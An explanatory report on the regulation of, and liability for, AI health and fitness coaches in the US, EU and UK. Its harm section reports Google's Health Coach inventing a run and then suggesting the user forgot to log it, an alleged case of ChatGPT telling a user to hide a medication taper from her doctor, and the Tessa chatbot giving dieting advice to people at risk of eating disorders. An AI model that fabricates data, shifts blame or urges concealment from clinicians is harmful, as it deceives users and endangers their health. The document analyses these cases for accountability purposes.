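Two US programmes gather evidence while patients are using a product. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, began a ten-year payment model called ACCESS in July 2026. ACCESS pays organizations that use technology to manage chronic conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression, but pays the full amount only if patients' measured results are good enough. Under TEMPO, a companion pilot announced in December 2025, the FDA lets selected makers supply digital health devices for patients in ACCESS without the usual premarket authorization, as long as they collect and report data on how those patients do.

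ACCESS ties Medicare payment to health outcomes, so a coach that sends excellent messages without lowering blood pressure would earn less. But comparing patients with their own starting point doesn't show what caused a change. Suppose someone's systolic pressure averages 138 and varies from day to day. If they join after a reading of 146 and have an ordinary reading of 138 a year later, their recorded pressure has fallen 8 points without any help from the software. Medicare can pay for that drop as a success, but the FDA would need a comparison group before treating it as evidence that the device works.

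### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, also covers software based on its intended purpose. It excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls in class IIa or higher, and its maker needs a clinical evaluation and a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that checks devices before sale. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, including its rules for software.

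The EU's AI Act phases in its duties. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot makers have had to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, and this applies to a language-model coach even if it is only a wellness product. AI in a medical device that a notified body must assess counts as high-risk. Its maker has to keep logs, state the system's accuracy and known risks in the instructions, and design it so that people can oversee it and stay alert to automation bias. These duties were to start on 2 August 2027 for medical devices under the 2024 text, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by a year. As with the FDA's change plans, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment don't require a new assessment.

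In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices but, again, not pure lifestyle apps. Its older rules put much medical software in the lowest class, where makers certify their own products. Since June 2025, makers have had to meet stricter requirements for monitoring their devices after sale. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators test how to assess difficult AI products, and in September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

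The National Health Service doesn't adopt a coach just because it is on sale. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes an evidence framework with three tiers. Tier A covers software that helps run services, tier B covers software that informs people or promotes good health, and tier C covers software that guides care, diagnoses or treats. A tier C product needs evidence that it is effective, preferably from a comparison with current care. NICE can also recommend a promising product for use while its maker collects more evidence, as it has done for digital weight-management services.

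| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for "helps you move more" | None before sale | None before sale | None before sale; NICE tier B for NHS use |
| Evidence for "treats type 2 diabetes" | FDA review, usually with clinical data | Clinical evaluation, usually checked by a notified body | Clinical evaluation; NICE tier C for NHS use |
| What a wellness coach must disclose about its AI | No specific federal duty | That the user is dealing with an AI, if it is a chatbot | No specific duty in the device rules |

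Of these requirements, only the EU's disclosure rule reaches ordinary users of a wellness coach. They learn that a machine wrote the message, but not that the watch recorded 90 steps in 40 minutes, or how often the software mistakes weightlifting for sitting. None of these regulators requires a wellness coach to give that information with its advice. NICE could ask for some of it when the NHS is the buyer, but most subscribers pay for a coach themselves, and nobody assesses the product on their behalf.

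## Reports of harm and who is liable

Trials of a few hundred people are too small to find rare injuries, and regulators review few automated wellness coaches before sale. Most evidence of harm therefore comes after launch, from recalls, complaints, journalists' tests and lawsuits.

### What a report can show

One true report proves that a failure can happen, and a detailed one shows how. It can't show how often, because the number of reports is roughly

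$$R = N \times h \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of users, $h$ the share who come to harm and $r$ the share of those who report it. If a coach with 500,000 users draws 50 reports and everyone who got hurt reported it, the harm reached one user in 10,000. If only one in a hundred reported it, the harm reached one user in 100. Nothing in the 50 reports tells these apart.

For wellness products $r$ is probably tiny. In the US, the maker of a medical device must normally tell the FDA within 30 days about a death or serious injury that the device may have caused, but the maker of a wellness product has no such duty. Users also rarely connect an injury to the product. Someone who hurts a knee on a suggested walk will usually put it down to a bad knee, and the message that suggested the walk may be gone by the time a doctor asks.

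Public databases fill a little of the gap. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories about AI failures and uses AI to label them. Such a database covers what journalists notice, so it is more likely to include a technology reviewer's trouble with a new fitness band than a pensioner's overexertion on the stairs.

### Sensing: glucose sensors that read too low

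On 24 November 2025, Abbott wrote to tell customers that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors were giving falsely low glucose readings. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault as of 7 January 2026. The agency put the recall in its most serious class.

A person whose glucose is 190 mg/dL but whose sensor shows 65 will think they are about to faint. They eat sugar or skip their insulin, and their glucose rises. If the sensor still reads low, they do it again. A pump that relies on the sensor would cut the insulin automatically, and a coach with access to the same data might recommend a snack.

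The FDA's accuracy rule for these sensors forbids that pair of values in the maker's clinical study, so the FDA had anticipated the danger. The fault arose later, and Abbott blamed a manufacturing problem, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries*. A study of well-made sensors can't rule out such a problem.

The recall covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, where about 60 of the injuries and none of the deaths occurred, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*. That is one injury per 50,000 sensors, but a wearer's risk could be higher or lower. It could be higher because many of the sensors may never have been worn, not all of them read low, some injuries surely went unreported, and a person who wears sensors all year uses about 25 of them. It could be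 lower because people with diabetes sometimes fall dangerously ill even with accurate sensors, and "associated" doesn't mean that anyone proved the cause.

The FDA's first alert listed 736 injuries as of 14 November. The 124 added by January could be new injuries, or old ones that people linked to the sensor only after reading about it.

Still, the recall system worked. Patients could enter a serial number to learn whether their sensor was affected, get a free replacement, and check with a finger-prick in the meantime. The FDA had also handled an earlier recall of Libre 3 sensors that read too high, which can lead someone to inject too much insulin.

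### Inference: a run that never happened

In May 2026, days before Google's Health Coach went on general sale, the reviewer Will Sattelberg found that it had credited him with a run he had not taken, though it had correctly used his previous night's sleep and a real workout. When he challenged it, the coach admitted that it had made up the run but suggested that he might have failed to record it, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026).

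His full review, 9to5Google's *Fitbit Air is a near-perfect fitness tracker* (2026), lists more errors from the next two weeks. The coach lost track of a weightlifting session until he showed it a screenshot. It mistook his push mower for a bike and kept calling the session a "ride" after he corrected the entry. Either the coach or the app added 15 minutes of kickboxing, which took him more than a day to delete. The band's times and distances were close to those of an Apple Watch, so the errors came mostly from how the software interpreted the data.

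Nobody was hurt. A falsely recorded run might lead a healthy person to miss one workout, but because exercise lowers the need for insulin, a user with diabetes who asked the coach about food that evening could get dangerous advice.

Sattelberg puts the run at six miles, Android Authority at five, and the OECD's *Google AI Health Coach Fabricates Fitness Data, Undermining Trust* at 8.4 kilometres, a little over five miles. All three describe the same event on one man's phone, so the repetition adds no evidence. The OECD labels the event as economic, psychological and reputational harm, among other things, which seems too strong for one morning's trouble with an app. One reviewer's report of half a dozen errors in a fortnight is stronger evidence. He would have been very unlucky if such errors were one-in-10,000 events, although reviewers who had no trouble had less reason to write about it.

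### Advice: the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people worried about their eating. Although it used no sensors, it is the clearest case of advice that would be ordinary for almost anyone else but was wrong for the person who received it.

Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues had tested an early version of the Tessa chatbot, which could send only replies its designers had written, in a randomized trial published in 2022. The trial enrolled 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. After three and six months, the women given the chatbot worried less about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

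Cass, the company that ran the software, then added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. In late May 2023 an activist, Sharon Maxwell, published screenshots in which Tessa advised losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. The association took the chatbot down almost immediately. In interviews with NPR the following month, Cass's chief executive said the contract covered the upgrade, but the association's chief executive said it had never approved one.

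Doctors give much the same advice to overweight adults, so a rater who saw only the text would mark it as medical consensus. The same advice can cause a relapse in someone recovering from anorexia. The trial was sound, but it didn't protect users because the product had changed since the researchers tested it. The number of other users who got similar advice is unknown.

### Who might have to answer

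At least three organizations contributed to what happened with Tessa, and a coach for patients can involve more. For example, a hospital might give heart patients a walking coach that one company built on another company's language model. If a patient mentions chest pain, the coach might reply that he is only 900 steps from his goal.

The product's maker chose its inputs, instructions and tests. The model supplier trained the model and may have changed it recently. A cardiologist may have set the step goal, and owes the patient the care expected of a reasonable professional. The hospital picked the product and decided how many staff would read its alerts. The patient kept walking, and a court in most US states would reduce his compensation by his share of the fault. Contracts between the companies may settle who finally pays, but they don't bind the patient.

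Li, Bian and Wu (2026), in *Ethical examination of AI coaches*, warn that unclear responsibility makes it hard for victims to get justice. In their example, software produces an athlete's training plan, a human coach can adjust it, and the athlete confirms it on a phone. If the plan causes an injury, each party can point out that someone else approved it.

For prescription products, most US courts hold that the maker's duty is to warn the prescriber. Someone who downloads a wellness coaching app has no prescriber, so the maker has to warn the user directly.

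### The claims an injured person can bring

| Claim | What the person has to prove | How it could arise with a coach |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product is less safe than ordinary users expect, or its risks outweigh its benefits | It urges hard exercise without ever asking about heart disease |
| Failure to warn | The maker knew, or could have known, of a danger and warned too little | Its step counter misses slow walkers, and stroke patients never hear of it |
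| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | The maker switches to a new model without rerunning its safety tests |
| Unlicensed practice of medicine | The software did what state law reserves for licensed people | It tells a user how to come off a prescription drug |
| Misleading advertising | The claims deceived buyers, who lost money | It promises laboratory-grade sleep data and doesn't deliver them |

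Defective design claims appeal to plaintiffs because strict liability doesn't require them to show that anyone was careless. But strict liability applies only to products, so lawyers plead several claims together. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, includes strict-liability and negligence versions of both the design claim and the warning claim. It also includes claims of unfair competition and negligent undertaking, which means carelessness in a task the company took on voluntarily. If a judge decides that a chatbot is not a product, the negligence claims can still proceed.

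A claim of unlicensed practice may add little, because the person still has to prove that bad advice, rather than the missing licence, harmed them. The claim could matter more for deciding which kinds of advice require a licence. Personal trainers generally need no state licence to tell people to walk, so a prompt to walk is legally safe, but a recommended drug dose is not.

Skipping FDA review under the agency's wellness policy does not protect a maker from liability. Federal law shields devices that went through the FDA's strictest review from many state lawsuits, but it does not shield products the agency never examined. The defence lawyer Jamie Lanphear notes that private people can't sue merely because a company skipped review, although she expects plaintiffs' lawyers to tell juries about it.

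### The 2026 suits over ChatGPT's medical advice

The closest cases so far concern a general chatbot that received no data from a wearable. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, OpenAI says the chatbot isn't meant to replace medical professionals.

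The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman in Seattle with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in the same court on 27 October. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) sets out their account. Wan took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day, worried that it was affecting her speech, and had job interviews ahead. The parents allege that on 16 January the model GPT-4o began a plan to take her off the drug in about 25 days. They also allege that it advised her not to tell her doctor and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured her level of the drug. She died around 12 February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her lamotrigine level was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14.

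OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that she had used an older version that is no longer available. That reply is relevant to the court-ordered changes to ChatGPT's safeguards that the parents want, but it has little bearing on compensation for what happened in January.

The company could also point out that 25 days is longer than the two-week minimum for tapering on the drug's label. But following the label's schedule doesn't replace a doctor's decision that the patient can stop taking the drug. If the chat logs confirm the alleged advice to hide the taper, that advice will be much harder to defend than the schedule.

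Neither case has gone to trial, and all of these claims remain allegations. In November, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families in related San Francisco suits over self-harm and suicide were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### Misleading claims and the Oura suit

A buyer can sue over advertising without being physically injured. A proposed class action in California accuses Oura of overstating how well its ring tracks sleep stages, according to the OECD's *Oura Ring Faces Lawsuit Over Inaccurate AI Sleep Tracking Claims*. The alleged harm is mainly financial, since buyers say they paid for accuracy they didn't get.

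Accuracy studies matter especially in this kind of case. The 53% accuracy on sleep stages reported for the third-generation Oura ring doesn't decide the case alone, because the outcome also depends on what Oura promised and how an ordinary buyer would understand it. A company that published its error rates next to its sleep scores would be hard to sue on this ground.

Google has said that scientists worked on its coach to ensure its guidance rests on "credible, evidence-based insights". A subscriber who received advice based on a run that never happened could argue that the advice did not meet that description, but the monthly fee is too small a loss to justify an individual lawsuit.

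### Is a coach's message a product or speech?

US product liability law developed around physical goods, and Lanphear describes three ways courts have recently applied it to software. Some courts assess each feature separately. A federal court in California, for example, compared social-media features such as parental controls with tangible things and allowed design claims to proceed. Others consider the whole app, as a Florida court did when it ruled that the dating app Grindr was a product because a company had designed it, mass-marketed it and profited from it. A third group allows claims about how software works but dismisses claims about what it expresses.

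A missing limit on the number of prompts, or a detector that mistakes slow walking for sitting, would probably count as design under any of these approaches. A sentence from a language model is harder to classify, because the harm comes from the words themselves. Plaintiffs can argue that no person wrote the sentence and that the company designed the system that produced it.

OpenAI's rival Character.AI made a free-speech argument in a Florida case, but the judge rejected it and let most of the family's claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling came early in the case and the parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court set a precedent. Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, probably gives these companies little protection, because their software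 produces the text itself.

The maker of a sensor-fed coach is probably in a weaker legal position than the maker of a general chatbot. The message "You have been still for 40 minutes" describes one person's body using data from a device the company also sold, and it is more like a gauge reading than a page in a book.

### What a disclaimer does

The disclaimer "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" supports the company's case that the product is not a medical device, serves as a warning, and becomes a term in the contract that the user accepts. Lanphear expects such terms to be central to any defence but doubts that they will be enough. A company that invites people to upload lab results and ask what they mean will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen that use. Courts have been sceptical of blaming users for doing what a design encourages.

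Terms of use that send people to a doctor offer little protection if the chatbot tells a user to keep something from the doctor, as Wan's parents allege. In experiments, generic warnings also seldom change what people do. A specific message at the right moment, such as "your watch has no readings for last night, so ignore today's recovery score", protects the user better, and probably the maker too.

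### Proving that the advice caused the harm

Lanphear thinks causation may be the defence's best argument. A claimant has to show that they wouldn't have acted the same way without the advice, and that acting on it caused the injury. Wan already wanted to be off the drug, so OpenAI could argue that she would have stopped anyway. Sudden death also kills about one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, including people who take their medication.

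For the second step, many US courts ask whether the product more than doubled the risk. The reasoning is that if exposure multiplies the risk by $RR$, the probability that it caused a given case is

$$P = \frac{RR-1}{RR}$$

which passes 50% only when $RR$ is above 2. This is awkward for coaches. Say that 100,000 people would normally suffer 1,000 knee injuries in a year, and that a pushy coach raises the number to 1,200 (invented figures). The coach has injured 200 people. But $RR$ is 1.2, so for any one of the 1,200 the probability is 17%, and on statistics alone every one of them would lose. Lawsuits are a poor way to police small increases in common injuries, and a coach that causes harm will mostly cause that kind.

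Evidence about the individual can support a claim that would otherwise fail. A log showing a prompt at 3.00, the start of a walk at 3.04 and a fall at 3.11 is far better evidence about that person's injury than an average across users.

That evidence is fragile because the advice is personal and the software changes. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so an expert can no longer test Wan's questions on it there. Even with access to the model, an expert couldn't reliably reproduce its answers, because language models can respond differently to the same question. If four of 25 reruns produced harmful answers, that would show that the model could give such advice, but not that it gave it to Wan. Reruns would also need the user's history, and Wan sent an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication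 decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Published tests have a similar limit. The Mount Sinai team tested ChatGPT Health, a different product on a different model, so its results can show that a danger was foreseeable but not what happened to Wan.

Changes between versions can also help claimants. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* reports that another couple sued OpenAI over their son's fatal overdose. They allege that ChatGPT refused to answer his questions about recreational drugs until GPT-4o arrived in May 2024 with new instructions. If that is right, the old version is evidence that a safer design existed.

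### What changes in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Each country has to write the new rules into its own law, and people can then claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data without proving negligence.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a watch or in the cloud. It also covers digital services that a product needs to work, and its preamble gives the example of a health-monitoring service that relies on a device's sensors. A wristband with a coaching subscription comes close to that description. The supplier of a faulty component, which could include the company behind the language model, can be liable alongside the maker. If the maker is outside the EU, the claimant can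 claim against its importer or EU representative. Contracts can't exclude this liability, so a disclaimer may warn users but can't remove their right to sue.

Makers could previously avoid liability by showing that the defect wasn't there when they sold the product. They now lose that defence if the defect came from an update, or from a missing safety update, within their control. Tessa's upgrade would have been a good test of this rule. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, which matters for any coach that adjusts itself every night.

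The rules on evidence may matter most. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the case is so technical that proof remains excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, unless the company rebuts it. Wan's parents would have an easier start under these rules than in California.

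The directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the 1985 rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not defective because its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A maker could still argue that a coach's message is the same sort of information. The better reading is probably that the software differs from a newspaper because it uses a person's data to pick advice for that person, but no court has yet decided this. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial loss, so an Oura-style claim would have to rest on consumer law.

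### Records that would let someone trace responsibility

| Record | What it should contain | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The readings used, gaps, signal quality, the sensor's serial number | Whether the sensor failed |
| Version | The model, its instructions, the rules, the sensor algorithm, and who changed each one and when | Whose change came before the failure |
| Message | The exact words, when they went out and whether the user opened them | What the user was told |
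| Reason | The inferred state, its probability, and the rule or data that led to the message | Whether the inference or the advice failed |
| People | Goals a clinician set, alerts that staff saw, corrections the user made | Whether someone could have stopped it |

In the glucose sensor case, the serial number distinguishes a faulty sensor from a sound one. If the log for Google's coach showed a run in the message but none in the input data, anyone checking it could trace the error to the language model within minutes and rule out the explanation that the user had forgotten to press a button. Tessa's version record would show the day its replies stopped being the ones the researchers had tested.

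The reason for a message has to come from the system's records, not from asking the chatbot afterwards, because a language model can generate a justification for any message. For a simple coach, saved probabilities like those in HeartSteps are enough. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the full text it received, including any stored memories about the user.

Storage needs don't justify failing to keep a log. One message a day to 500,000 people makes about 180 million records a year, which at five kilobytes each would fit on a one-terabyte disk. Privacy is a better objection, because the log records intimate details of a person's body over time. Makers can reduce that risk by keeping only the readings behind each message instead of every heartbeat, by restricting who can open the log, and by giving users their own copy. Deleting everything after a month would also protect privacy,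 but many injured people would not find a lawyer until after the evidence was gone.

Makers also have a reason not to keep logs, since logs can be used against them in court. The EU directive only partly corrects this. Its presumption applies when a company withholds evidence it has, so it doesn't cover a company that never kept logs. The claimant would then have to rely on the rule for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. The AI Act's logging duty doesn't apply to ordinary automated wellness coaches.
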